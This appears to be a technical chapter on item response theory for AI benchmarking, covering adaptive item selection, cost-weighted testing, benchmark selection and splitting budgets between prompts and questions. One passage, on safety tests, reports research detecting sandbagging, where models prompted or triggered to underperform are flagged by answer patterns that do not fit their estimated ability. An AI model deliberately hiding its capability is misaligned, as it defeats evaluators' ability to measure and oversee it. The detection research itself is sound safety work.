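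Xu and colleagues fitted this to four sets of mathematics problems. They tested each model with and without a worked example in the prompt, and had 138 test-takers after removing models that solved nothing. On all four sets ρ was strongly negative, meaning that stronger models wrote longer reasoning. Adding length also reduced the mean error on held-out answers to 0.183, from 0.269 with ordinary IRT.

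The direct gain in precision has a limit. Even if speed is known exactly, length adds only 1/(1 − ρ²) − 1 to the information about ability, however long the test is. When ρ is −0.8, as in their simulations, this is 1.78, about as much as three items of discrimination 1 that the model has an even chance of solving.

Counting response length toward ability can reverse a ranking, which raises the question of whether it should count. On the 30 problems of AIME25, a competition test, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking solved 15 and used 5,168 tokens on average, while Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct solved 14 and used 5,922. Ordinary IRT ranked Thinking higher, but the joint model ranked Instruct higher. Xu and colleagues attribute the reversal to Instruct's longer reasoning.

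Xu and colleagues argue that length reflects a model's own behaviour because the model controls how much it writes, but it does so only within limits that the testers set. They chose the prompts and capped reasoning at 10,240 tokens. Qwen3-32B averaged 8,333 tokens on AIME25, so the cap may have cut off many of its attempts. If so, its recorded length partly measures the cap. If a tester switched a model to high effort and it gave the same answers with longer reasoning, the joint model would raise its estimate of the tested model's ability, even though that model had solved nothing more.

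"Speed" is therefore also the sum of a model's tendency and a setting's effect. To separate the two, testers need to run the same models at several effort levels, with a cap high enough that few attempts reach it. Xu and colleagues identify a further weakness, that some models reason at length and still get hard problems wrong. Using a single correlation for all models would then make the ability estimates for these models too high because their reasoning is long.

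### Few models and many items

Profiles that rely on estimated item parameters need many test-takers. Human tests often have thousands of students and a few dozen questions, while AI benchmarks tend to have thousands of questions and far fewer models. Adding questions makes the ability estimates more precise, but the analyst must also estimate each new question's difficulty and discrimination from the same few models.

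*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) explains that an item has no finite best-fitting difficulty if every model solves it or every model fails it. Similarly, an item that perfectly separates the stronger models from the weaker ones has no finite best-fitting discrimination. Both problems are more likely when there are few models.

Suppose 25 models are known to have an ability of −2 and another 25 an ability of 2. All the strong models solve an item and none of the weak ones do. Any difficulty between −2 and 2 fits these results perfectly if the discrimination is high enough, so the profile likelihood for difficulty is flat across that range. The interval for discrimination runs from about 1.6 to infinity. If a new model solves the item, the testers learn that it is probably better than the weak group, but not where its ability lies between the two groups.

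Xu and colleagues found failures of this kind in real data. They chose 100 informative mathematics problems and compared item parameters estimated from some of their test-takers with those estimated from all 140. With 50 test-takers, ordinary IRT's discrimination estimates were unusable, with an error of 28.8. The error fell to 5.5 with 75 test-takers and 0.9 with 100. Adding reasoning length cut the error to 3.9 with 50 test-takers but made little difference with 75 or more.

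Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, studied the problem more widely, with 18,000 simulated conditions based on six benchmarks and three IRT models. They compared four ways of estimating the parameters:

- **Marginal maximum likelihood** averages over an assumed distribution of abilities and finds the item parameters that fit best.
- **Markov chain Monte Carlo** draws many plausible sets of parameter values.
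- **Variational inference** replaces the exact distribution of plausible values with a simpler one that is faster to fit.
- **A pseudo-Siamese network** is a neural network with separate branches for models and items.

Classical estimators could become infeasible on large benchmarks. Methods that scale could give unreliable rankings and item parameters when there were few models or when the models' abilities weren't normally distributed. Abilities often aren't normally distributed in practice, because the tested models may fall into clusters or include many weak models and a few strong ones. Getting a ranking quickly therefore doesn't show that the data support it. Jiang and colleagues recommend checking sample sizes and diagnostics before relying on a ranking.

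Six models were enough for Prunty and colleagues to build profiles because they took the demands from ratings instead of estimating them. The profiles therefore depend on those ratings being right. The two raters agreed so little about attention and remembering to do future tasks that the researchers dropped both abilities.

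## Choosing questions and benchmarks by information per token

Once testers have a difficulty and a discrimination for every item, they don't need to run every item. An item that a model will almost certainly solve, or almost certainly fail, adds little to what they already know. They can pick the items that narrow the ability estimate most for the tokens they use.

### Adaptive testing

Adaptive testing chooses one item at a time:

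1. Start with a rough estimate of the model's ability, such as the average for earlier models.
2. Find the unused item with the most Fisher information at that estimate.
3. Run the item and update the estimate.
4. Stop if the standard error is small enough or the evaluation budget has run out. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

In the Rasch model, the most informative item is the one whose difficulty is closest to the current ability estimate. The table shows the first three rounds of an invented test, using a bell-shaped prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The prior is needed at this stage because, without it, a single solved item gives no finite best estimate.

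| Round | Difficulty of the item | Result | New estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | solved | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.40 | failed | 0.07 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.07 | solved | 0.35 | 0.76 |

Reaching a standard error of 0.3 takes a little over 40 items if every item's difficulty matches the model's ability, but about 112 with items that the model solves 90% of the time.

Even though earlier answers determine which items come later, the analyst can still use the ordinary likelihood if the choice of items depends only on the answers so far, and not on the ability itself. *How much can a human being lift?* (Leonelli, 2026) gives this condition in a study that treats each attempt in Olympic weightlifting as a test item. An algorithm that uses only the answers meets the condition, but a weightlifter who picks the next weight from private knowledge of their own strength does not.

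### Fluid Benchmarking

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, applied adaptive testing to language models during pretraining, when developers test many unfinished versions (checkpoints) of the same model. They estimated each item's difficulty and discrimination from 102 models' results on a public leaderboard, fitting a separate two-parameter model for each of six benchmarks. They then tested 61 to 94 checkpoints from each of six other models, the largest with 65 billion parameters.

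To check validity, they used a checkpoint's result on one benchmark to predict its rank on another benchmark for the same skill, such as common-sense reasoning. They compared three methods: accuracy on random items, an IRT ability estimate from random items, and an ability estimate from adaptively chosen items. They also measured how much each model's results fluctuated between checkpoints, relative to their overall change during training. Lower values are better in both halves of the table.

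| Measure | Items per benchmark | Random items, accuracy | Random items, IRT | Adaptive items, IRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicted rank | 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| | 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| | 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Jumps between checkpoints | 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| | 100 | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| | 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

Most of the improvement in predicted rank comes from IRT scoring, while most of the reduction in jumps comes from choosing items adaptively. A good fixed set of items can predict ranks almost as well as an adaptive test. With about 143 items per benchmark, metabench, an earlier fixed set, had a rank error of 8.7, compared with 8.6 for the adaptive test, but its results jumped about three times as much.

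Adaptive selection also picked fewer mislabelled questions. Random selections of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled questions on average, compared with 0.01 for adaptive selections. Strong models are often marked wrong on a question with an incorrect answer key, so its estimated discrimination is low and the algorithm rarely picks it.

Hofmann and colleagues also tried stopping the test when the standard error fell below the average gap between neighbouring models on the leaderboard. For one model on one benchmark, this took about 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway through. A fixed number of items would have been more than needed early in training or too few midway through.

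### Several abilities: D-, A- and V-optimal designs

When a model has several abilities, a single item can provide information about more than one of them, so the item's Fisher information is a matrix. The diagonal entries describe the information about each ability, and the off-diagonal entries describe how the item links the abilities. Summing these matrices over the items already run and inverting the total gives the approximate covariance matrix of the ability estimates, with their variances on the diagonal.

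The tester wants this covariance matrix to be small, and optimal experimental design offers several definitions of small:

- **A D-optimal design** minimises the determinant of the matrix, which shrinks the volume of the joint confidence region for all the abilities.
- **An A-optimal design** minimises the sum of the variances.
- **A V-optimal design** minimises the variance of the predictions for a chosen set of target items.

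These criteria can favour different items. In an invented example, the estimates of mathematics and coding ability are uncorrelated, with variances of 1 and 0.5. The tester can run a mathematics item with discrimination 1 or a coding item with discrimination 1.5, and the model has a 50% chance of answering either correctly. The targets are one mathematics item and nine coding items, all with discrimination 1.

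| | After the mathematics item | After the coding item |
|---|---|---|
| Variance for mathematics | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Variance for coding | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Determinant (D) | 0.40 | **0.39** |
| Sum of variances (A) | **1.30** | 1.39 |
| Variance summed over the targets (V) | 5.30 | **4.51** |

The A-criterion favours the mathematics item because mathematics has the larger variance to reduce. The D-criterion compares proportional reductions, so it slightly favours the sharper coding item. The V-criterion clearly favours the coding item because most of the targets depend on coding. If nine of the ten targets depended on mathematics, the V-criterion would favour the mathematics item, so the choice between these designs depends on the estimand.

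### The V-optimal score

Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, use V-optimality to choose test items for language models, after finding that it worked best in preliminary experiments. They score each candidate item by

score = w a² (cᵀMc) / (1 + w a² Kᵀc)

The letters stand for the following:

- **K** lists how much the item depends on each ability, and a is its discrimination.
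- **w** is P(1 − P), where P is the model's estimated chance of solving the item.
- **c** is C × K, where C is the current covariance matrix of the ability estimates.
- **M** adds up a²KKᵀ over all the target items, so it gives more weight to abilities that the targets need.

The score is the expected fall in the variance summed over the targets. In the invented example, that sum starts at 5.5. For the mathematics item, w is 0.25 and cᵀMc is 1, so the score is 0.25 / 1.25, or 0.2. For the coding item, w × a² is 0.5625 and cᵀMc is 2.25, so the score is 1.27 / 1.28, or 0.99. Subtracting each score from 5.5 gives the table's values of 5.30 and 4.51.

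The variance here is in the predicted log-odds, so a target item that the model solves 99% of the time counts as much as one it solves half the time, although the same error in log-odds changes the first success rate far less. A tester who cares about errors in percentage points could give less weight to targets with success rates near 0% or 100%.

### Dividing by the cost

With GPT-4o, an average question about finding errors in tables costs 60 times as much as one about world religions. Krumdick and colleagues therefore divide each question's score by the average total of input and output tokens that earlier models used on it.

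The effect is easiest to see with a single ability and a discrimination of 1. The table compares two invented items:

| | Harder item | Easier item |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 50% | 90% |
| Information | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Cost in tokens | 2,000 | 300 |
| Information per thousand tokens | 0.125 | 0.30 |
| Items of this kind for a standard error of 0.45 | 20 | 56 |
| Total tokens | 40,000 | 16,800 |

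The harder item gives nearly three times as much information, but the easier one gives more than twice as much per token. This advantage depends on the ability estimate being roughly right. If the model's true ability is more than about 1.7 logits above the estimate, it solves over 98% of the easier items and over 84% of the harder ones, and the harder ones then give more information per token.

Careless mistakes also bias the ability estimate more when the items are easy. Suppose a formatting fault spoils 2% of the model's correct answers. Success on the easier items falls from 90% to 88.2%, which lowers the ability estimate by 0.19 logits. On the harder items, the same fault lowers it by only 0.04 logits. Adding more easy items reduces the standard error but not this bias, so the design that needs the fewest tokens to reach a given standard error may not be the most accurate.

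### Sixteen items, 112 tasks

To test their method, Krumdick and colleagues built the Wide-scale Item Level Dataset (WILD). It contains 65 models' answers to 109,564 items, in 163 tasks from 27 benchmarks. Every model answered every item in the same testing framework. The models range from one with half a billion parameters to commercial ones such as GPT-4.1.

The study split the models at random 20 times, each time using 55 to estimate item parameters and 10 for testing. Each test model answered a few items from some tasks, and the method was used to predict its accuracy on other tasks. The statistical model describes each AI model by three abilities, including a general one that affects performance on every item.

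After 16 adaptively chosen items, the average error over 112 unseen tasks was below 7 percentage points, and after 128 items it was below 6. Some of this error is sampling noise, because the researchers measured each model's accuracy on 128 held-out items per task. Even perfect knowledge of a model's success rate would leave an average error of up to 3.5 points.

Dividing each item's information by the tokens it uses reduced the tokens needed to reach an error of 7 points from 141,000 to 22,000. Random selection needed almost 400,000. Choosing the items that used the fewest tokens performed much worse than choosing by information per token, so low token use alone doesn't explain the reduction. For example, the method often chose short questions from MMLU's "miscellaneous" section but largely ignored some less informative benchmarks that also used few tokens.

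The method also strongly favored SQuAD, a reading test with several questions about each passage. If the chosen questions share passages, local independence may fail and the calculated information will be too high.

Plain regression was a strong competitor to the IRT model. For each target task, Krumdick and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts a model's score from its answers to the items it has attempted. When items were chosen at random, regression did best if they all came from a single task or were very numerous. It also overtook a fixed V-optimal selection at 1,024 items. Each regression is fitted to one target task, whereas the IRT model uses the same abilities to predict every task. With enough answers, fitting each task separately helps prediction more than the IRT model's shared structure does.

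Modeling several abilities instead of one doesn't always reduce error. Using 16 items to estimate accuracy on the task they came from gave an error of 5.5 points with the three-ability model, 5.4 with a single-ability model and 6.3 with regression. The extra abilities help mainly in predicting results on other tasks.

Neither approach can predict performance on a completely new benchmark, because both need earlier models' results on the target tasks. The IRT model needs them to estimate item parameters, and the regression needs them as training data.

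### Choosing whole benchmarks

A tester may have to run whole benchmarks if earlier results are available only as total scores. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) covers how to choose a few benchmarks that predict a new model's scores on the rest. The predictions come from a linear regression based on how benchmark scores correlate across earlier models.

The natural objective is explained variance, which adds up the share of each benchmark's variance that the selected benchmarks explain. Smola recommends a simpler objective called facility location. It scores each benchmark by its highest correlation with any selected benchmark, counting negative correlations as 0. The name comes from the problem of placing a few warehouses so that every customer is close to one.

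A greedy algorithm adds one benchmark at a time, always the one that raises the objective most. The table gives invented correlations between four benchmarks:

| | Chemistry A | Chemistry B | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Chemistry B | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Coding | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Mathematics | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |

Chemistry A comes first because its row has the highest total, 3.1. Chemistry B would have added 3.0 as a first choice, but now adds only 0.1, because Chemistry A already represents it well. Mathematics would add 0.4 and coding 0.5, so coding comes second.

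The falling value of Chemistry B illustrates submodularity, which means that a benchmark never adds more to a larger selection than to a smaller one contained in it. Facility location is submodular, is 0 when nothing is selected, and never falls when a benchmark is added. By a classical theorem, greedy selection on any objective with these three properties reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best value possible with the same number of benchmarks.

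If benchmarks use different numbers of tokens, the algorithm repeatedly adds the benchmark with the largest gain per token among those that fit the remaining budget. It then compares the resulting set with the best single benchmark that fits the full budget. The better of the two reaches at least half the earlier guarantee, or about 32% of the optimum. Explained variance isn't submodular, so its guarantee depends on the data.

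In practice, the greedy algorithm does much better than these limits. With three benchmarks, facility location averaged at least 98.8% of the optimum on each of the four main data sets. However, the guarantee applies to the objective calculated from estimated correlations, so it doesn't limit the error in a new model's predicted scores.

Smola compared several objectives on 11 tables of public results. The figures below give the share of variance (R²) in held-out models' other scores that five selected benchmarks explained. A value below 0 means the predictions were worse than predicting the average of the earlier models.

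| Data | Models | Benchmarks | Facility location | Explained variance | Entropy | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU subjects | 5,452 | 57 | 0.919 | 0.920 | 0.913 | 0.890 |
| Text-embedding tasks (MTEB) | 263 | 56 | 0.767 | 0.790 | 0.746 | 0.744 |
| Nine merged leaderboards | 118 | 114 | 0.614 | 0.593 | 0.503 | 0.563 |
| Papers and model cards (BenchPress) | 83 | 49 | 0.053 | −0.085 | −0.300 | 0.120 |

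Selecting by entropy means choosing the benchmarks whose scores are jointly most uncertain. Smola notes that entropy corresponds to D-optimality and explained variance to A-optimality. Entropy does worse than explained variance because each step adds the benchmark hardest to predict from those already chosen, which may be little help in predicting the others.

An earlier version of the paper recommended mutual information as the objective instead of entropy because it performed better for small selections. Smola has withdrawn that advice because the result depended on how rounding errors broke a tie for the first selection under entropy.

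With a budget of 1% of MMLU's questions, facility location did better than random selection only when it took the size of each subject into account. Its R² was 0.836 with subject size and 0.373 without, compared with 0.707 for random selection.

The last row of the table gives reason for caution in using these methods on developers' published results. The dataset behind that row is only 34% filled, and no method did significantly better on it than random selection. When benchmarks were selected by explained variance, the estimated correlations implied an R² of 0.756 but the actual R² was −0.085, so a tester who relied on the estimate would wrongly conclude that five benchmarks were enough.

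A high R² also needs careful reading, because it depends on how much the models differ. Suppose five benchmarks leave 8% of the variance unexplained across thousands of weak and strong models. If the variance among the leading models is only a tenth as large (an invented figure) and the errors are the same size, R² among them is about 0.2. Benchmarks that separate weak models from strong ones may therefore be little help in ranking the best.

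### Shorter safety tests

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* applies item selection to eight safety benchmarks, using more than 5,000 questions and 192 models. Three broad dimensions, which the paper calls refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, together explained 77% of the variation between models.

They built a fixed test of 25 items for each dimension. These 75 items were less than 2% of the full set, but they gave estimates within about 0.05 standard deviations of those from all the items. For several individual benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen items estimated the full score with 18 to 34% less error than ten random items, and gave rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.94 with the full results. They also cite Spagliardi and colleagues (2026), who used adaptive testing to recover full safety rankings at a cost at least 80% lower.

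A short test can accurately estimate a misleading quantity. Two of the benchmarks give higher scores for refusing harmful requests, while OR-Bench-Hard gives higher scores for answering harmless ones, and its scores were negatively correlated with scores on the other two. An average "safety score" partly cancels these tendencies out. Ten well-chosen items would reproduce that average with fewer questions, but they would have the same flaw.

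The researchers also looked for signs of sandbagging in the pattern of answers. A model's answers don't fit its estimated ability if it solves hard items but fails easy ones. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of honest models, this check detected 90% of runs in which a model underperformed on certain categories and 97% of runs in which a trigger in the item caused the underperformance.

Models that underperformed equally on everything looked less able, as expected from the earlier argument about withheld ability. The researchers detected 84% of those runs with 40 items by comparing the new ability estimate with an older one for the same model, which requires an earlier result from when the model wasn't underperforming. They created all of these cases by prompting, and they expect models trained to hide ability to be harder to catch.

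Adaptive testing may weaken the first check. It favours items the model has about an even chance of solving, so neither success nor failure on them is surprising. A tester worried about sandbagging should therefore include some easy items, even though they add little to the ability estimate.

### When item parameters come from other models

All these methods treat the item parameters as known, although the estimates can be unreliable when they come from few models. Choosing items by information makes this worse, because information rises with the square of discrimination, so the algorithm tends to pick items whose discrimination has been overestimated.

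For example, suppose 20 items have an estimated discrimination of 2 but a true discrimination of 1, and a new model is 1 logit above their difficulty. It will solve about 73% of them. Using the estimated discrimination of 2, the analyst will place the model only 0.5 logits above the items, with a 95% interval from about 0.01 to 0.99 that just misses the true value. Adding more items with the same error would narrow the interval around an estimate of about 0.5.

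The problem is most serious for a model stronger than all earlier ones. Hofmann and colleagues point out that items no earlier model solved get essentially the same maximum difficulty. An adaptive test of a stronger model will soon reach these items and can't rank them by difficulty. Krumdick and colleagues leave such items out when they fit their model and predict that every new model will fail them, so they will underestimate the first model that solves some of them. Smola cites research by Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) in which randomly chosen items combined with regression outperformed most IRT-based methods, and the IRT-based methods got worse when new models outperformed old ones.

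The main WILD analysis also leaves out explicit reasoning models, because they cost more and have extra settings such as reasoning effort. Krumdick and colleagues ran a pilot with one reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, using items from eight tasks to predict results on eight others. The predictions were not significantly less accurate with reasoning switched on. This is encouraging, but one model and 16 tasks are thin evidence. The pilot also provides little evidence about cost savings, because the token discount uses the average cost for earlier models, and reasoning models may use far more tokens on some items than on others. A tester could update these averages for each effort setting.

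Most WILD items are short questions with clear answers. Krumdick and colleagues acknowledge that long tasks with many steps or complex tools may require abilities that these items don't cover.

### What items near 50% leave unknown

An item that a model solves half the time is best for locating its ability, but it gives no information about how steeply success changes with difficulty. In the two-parameter model, the information about discrimination is

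(θ − b)² × P(1 − P)

An item gives no information about its discrimination (the slope of its response curve) when the model's ability θ equals the item's difficulty b. With a discrimination of 1, this information is highest for items that the model solves about 8% or 92% of the time. A test that concentrates on items the model solves about half the time will therefore miss a wrong slope.

Olympic weightlifting is a real example. Leonelli fitted a model to 117,892 attempts by 5,040 athletes. In the model, the chance of success falls as the weight rises above the athlete's capability. Athletes choose their own weights, usually close to their limit. In the men's snatch, they succeeded in 77% of first attempts, 63% of second attempts and 44% of third attempts. They almost never make attempts far from their limit, though such attempts would show how steeply the chance of success falls with weight.

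Leonelli computed a profile likelihood for the scale of the curve, which describes how much an athlete's maximum varies between attempts. In a simplified model of the men's snatch, the fit improved as the scale rose through the physically plausible range and was best at 12%, which would mean that athletes typically open 17% below what they can lift. Measurements of maximal strength rule this out, so Leonelli fixed the scale at 2% and also reported results for 1% and 3%. The profile wasn't flat, but it peaked at an impossible value, probably because the missing attempts made the estimate depend on assumptions about how athletes choose weights.

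Adaptive tests usually avoid this difficulty by reusing slopes from earlier models. But METR's slopes differ between AI models, and a new model's results on tasks it completes about 50% of the time can't show whether the borrowed slope fits. The fit matters when a tester wants to know which tasks the model completes 80% or 99% of the time.

If the tester wants to estimate ability and slope together, the D-optimal design has half the items at a success rate of about 18% and half at about 82%, assuming a slope of 1. Estimating the slope this way means that each item gives 42% less information about ability than an item with a 50% success rate.

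### Predicting scores and recovering ability

Krumdick and colleagues distinguish between predicting a model's true success rate on a task and predicting its score on a particular set of items. The score is easier to predict because it includes the items already run. A tester who has run 50 of a benchmark's 100 items already has half of the results that determine the final score. After all 100, the error is 0 even though the true success rate is still uncertain. They therefore grade predictions only on items that the method has never used.

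Good predictions on new items don't show that a method has recovered ability. Regression predicts scores without estimating any ability, and two sets of abilities that differ only by a rotation predict exactly the same answers.

In Hofmann and colleagues' study, Amber-6.7B became less truthful during pretraining, and its score on the TruthfulQA benchmark fell. But when they fitted a single ability to all six benchmarks, the model's estimated ability on TruthfulQA rose, because the fit gave most weight to the questions that followed the general trend. This is partly why they fitted a separate ability for each benchmark.

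Smola found a similar limit for whole benchmarks. Benchmarks selected without regard to a particular group, such as one type of text-embedding task, predicted results on that group no better than randomly selected benchmarks did. A small test can therefore be trusted mainly for the kinds of tasks its designers targeted, which are unlikely to include tasks that would reveal an unexpected dangerous ability.

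None of these methods corrects for poor elicitation. Suppose a model has an ability of 1.5 logits with a good prompt and 0.5 with the prompt the testers use (invented figures). An adaptive test will settle on items of difficulty 0.5, and the testers won't be able to tell from the answers that the prompt is at fault. If the estimate is exactly 0.5, the 95% interval after 10 such items runs from about −0.7 to 1.7, which includes 1.5. After 100 items it runs from 0.1 to 0.9. The extra items give a more precise estimate of ability with the poor prompt, but the interval no longer includes the model's ability with a good one.

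## Dividing an evaluation budget between elicitation and test questions

After 100 test questions with one prompt, a tester may learn more from trying a second prompt than from asking another 900 questions. But new elicitation settings, such as prompts, also cost money to build and check, so the tester has to divide the evaluation budget between settings and questions.

The cheapest thing to change is the wording of a question. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, argue that a score is evidence of capability only under some theory of how capability produces answers. Their theory for a single question is

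score = true performance + wording effect + random error

Most benchmarks word each question only one way. If true performance were 0.1 higher and the wording effect 0.1 lower, the expected score would be the same, so repeating the question can't separate the two. For the same reason, testers can't separate ability from the scaffold's effect when they use only one scaffold.

Jo and Wilson resolve it by assuming that wording effects average to zero over all the natural ways of asking the same question, so true performance is the average over those wordings. This assumption defines what is being estimated. Nobody has a complete list of natural wordings, so in practice testers average over the rewordings they generate. In a later version of the paper, Jo and Wilson accept that if the generated wordings are harder or easier than natural ones, the estimate is off by the average difference. They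 now present rewording as a robustness check and say that the true value is unknowable.

### What rewording does to scores

Jo and Wilson tested seven open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on eight tasks, such as finding a rhyme or judging whether an argument is valid. For each question, they drew 20 rewordings at random from about 150 per task and changed the order of any answer options. They then compared the average score on the rewordings with the score on the original wording.

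The two scores differed systematically in 38 of the 56 pairs of model and task, by up to 15 percentage points in either direction. If the comparisons used the usual 95% level, chance alone would produce about three such differences. On the rhyming task, the original wording lowered a Llama model's score and raised the scores of a Qwen and a Gemma model, so giving every model the same wording doesn't make the comparison fair. In a smaller test with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, the difference reached 8 points on a movie recommendation task.

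They also report that answers to different wordings of a question typically deviated from the question's average by 10 to 50 points. This deviation reflects luck as well as any effect of wording, because each rewording had only one answer, marked right or wrong. A model with a 50% chance of success on every wording would show a deviation of 50 points from luck alone.

To put an interval around the average score, Jo and Wilson use a clustered bootstrap:

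1. Draw a random sample of questions, with replacement, and keep all the rewordings of each question together.
2. Average the answers to each question, then average over the questions.
3. Repeat many times and take the middle 95% of the results.

Rewordings need to be grouped by question when calculating the standard error, because answers to the same question tend to agree. For example, if a test has 100 questions with 20 rewordings each, and the success rates for each question average 50% with a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error is about 3.1 points. Treating the 2,000 answers as independent would underestimate it at 1.1 points.

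Their second method is an adaptive test that asks several rewordings of each question it selects. It needed only 4 to 27% of the questions to reach standard errors comparable to those from the full set. The two methods mostly ranked the models in the same order.

The saving is probably overstated, because the adaptive test counts 20 rewordings of one question as 20 independent items. With 20 questions, each reworded 20 times, the calculated standard error would be 0.1 logits if every item had discrimination 1 and the model had an even chance of solving it. If the model always gets either all or none of a question's rewordings right, the true standard error is about 0.45 logits.

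### The variance floor

Testers can treat whole elicitation settings in the same way. In the formula log-odds = θ + e − b, suppose the effects e of all the settings a tester might reasonably use are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of s logits. Then θ is ability averaged over those settings, and e is a random effect, meaning the analyst treats it as a draw from that distribution.

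Rewordings are cheap enough that a tester can use a different one for each question, so their effects average out as the number of questions grows. A scaffold is expensive, and a tester usually runs every question in the same one. Because that scaffold affects every answer in the same way, adding questions does not average out its effect.

Suppose a tester runs n items of known difficulty in one setting, and the model has a 50% chance on each. Every item adds 0.25 to the Fisher information about the sum θ + e, for a total of I = n/4. The information left for θ after allowing for the unknown e is

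I − I² / (I + 1/s²)

The first term is the information the tester would have about θ if e were known. The second is the information lost because a change in e could explain the same answers as a change in θ. The 1/s² represents what the tester knows about e in advance. If the tester knows nothing about e in advance, 1/s² is 0, the second term equals I, and no information about θ is left, which is the flat profile from the one-scaffold example.

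When the tester does know s, the expression simplifies to I / (1 + s²I). The variance of the ability estimate is 1 divided by this:

variance = 4/n + s²

Adding items shrinks only the first term. The table uses an invented value of 0.5 for s. Its last column shows how often a 95% interval for average ability actually contains that average when the interval is calculated without accounting for the setting.

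| Items | Standard error | Coverage if the interval ignores the setting |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.54 | 53% |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 19% |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 6% |

The standard error can't fall below 0.5, however many items the tester runs. The interval calculated without accounting for the setting keeps shrinking around the wrong value, so its coverage gets worse as the tester adds items.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports this pattern in data from Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two models' answers. Messing had three AI models judge the same matches, using five prompts. With 100 matches, intervals based on one judge and one prompt covered the average over all judges and prompts reasonably often, but with 2,000 matches they did so only 78% of the time.

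The floor disappears if the tester only wants to measure ability under the one setting used. The variance is then 4/n, and 1,000 items give a standard error of 0.06 instead of 0.50. A company testing the exact set-up it will deploy can therefore spend its whole budget on items.

### The best split

If the tester divides the n items equally among K settings, the setting effects average out too:

variance = s²/K + 4/n

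Suppose that building a setting costs 100 units, running an item costs 1, and the budget is 1,000 (all invented, as is s = 0.5). At the best split, a little more money must reduce the variance equally whether it goes to settings or to items. An extra setting reduces the variance by about s²/K² for 100 units, and an extra item reduces it by about 4/n² for 1 unit. Setting s²/(100K²) equal to 4/n² gives

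n/K = (2/s) × √100 = 40

Each setting should therefore have 40 items. A setting with its items costs 140 units, so the budget covers about seven.

| Settings | Items in total | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 700 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 500 | 0.24 |
| **7** | **300** | **0.22** |
| 9 | 100 | 0.26 |

Using seven settings and 300 items instead of one setting and 900 items cuts the error by more than half. The split does not have to be exactly optimal, since any number of settings from five to nine gives a standard error of 0.26 or less.

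For other costs, the 100 in the formula becomes the cost of a setting divided by the cost of an item. If a new setting is only a new prompt and costs 1 unit, the best design uses 200 settings with four items each and has a standard error of 0.08. Choosing items by information per token would lower the 4/n term but not s²/K.

A wrong guess about s makes the chosen split only slightly worse. If s is really 0.2, the best design has five settings and a standard error of 0.126, compared with 0.138 for the seven-setting design. If s is 1, the best design has eight settings and a standard error of 0.38, compared with 0.40 for seven. The standard error that the tester reports depends much more on s.

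This is a design problem with a nuisance parameter. The classical theory of optimal design handles such problems with Dₛ-optimality, which means choosing the tests that best estimate a subset of the parameters after allowing for the rest. Educational testers have their own version, generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book. Testers estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from items, raters and occasions, then work out how many of each a new test should have, a step called a D-study.

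Messing applies D-studies to language models. On a set of 200 MMLU questions, the best plan was to use every question before adding prompts. At large budgets, this plan had about half the error of one that used every question but only one prompt. A third plan, which spent two-thirds of its attempts repeating the same prompts, had 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of the best one. Questions came first because their difficulty varied far more than the prompts' effects did.

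Jo and Wilson give similar advice for rewordings. A tester whose budget doesn't cover every question should include as many as possible while asking at least three rewordings of each. When the set of questions is fixed, they recommend Neyman allocation, which gives each question a number of attempts proportional to the standard deviation of its answers. For example, if two questions have standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.1 (invented figures) and the tester has 120 attempts, the first question gets 100 and the second gets 20. The tester has to estimate the standard deviations from a small pilot run.

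Ending a run early can also save money. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) compares shortened evaluations with full runs of 2,000 trials to check whether they support the same conclusions. With one setting and an s of 0.5, 4/n falls to a tenth of s² after 160 items, so a tester interested in average ability should probably spend the rest of the budget on a second setting.

### How large is s?

Published studies rarely report s in logits. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), for example, measures prompt sensitivity as the standard deviation of accuracy across prompt templates. A tester can convert a small standard deviation to logits by dividing it by P(1 − P), so 1 percentage point is about 0.04 logits when the success rate P is near 50%.

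Messing's results convert to small values of s. On MMLU, accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts. In 22,198 Terminal-Bench 2.0 runs of 17 models in six harnesses (scaffolds), the harness effect varied between models with a standard deviation of 3.5 points.

Some settings have much larger effects. *GPT-Fathom* (2023) reports that a slight change to the prompt template lowered Llama 2-70B's score on TriviaQA, a trivia benchmark, from 74.0% to 55.5%. The table also includes Ge and colleagues' estimates for coding scaffolds.

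| What varied | Result | In logits |
|---|---|---|
| Four prompts on MMLU (Messing) | 83.9% to 85.3% | s of about 0.05 |
| Six harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0, model-specific part only (Messing) | standard deviation of 3.5 points | s of about 0.14 at 50% success |
| One template change on TriviaQA (*GPT-Fathom*) | 74.0% to 55.5% | a single gap of 0.83 |
| 72 coding scaffolds (Ge and colleagues) | −2.95 to 1.45 | s of about 0.9, if effects are normally distributed |

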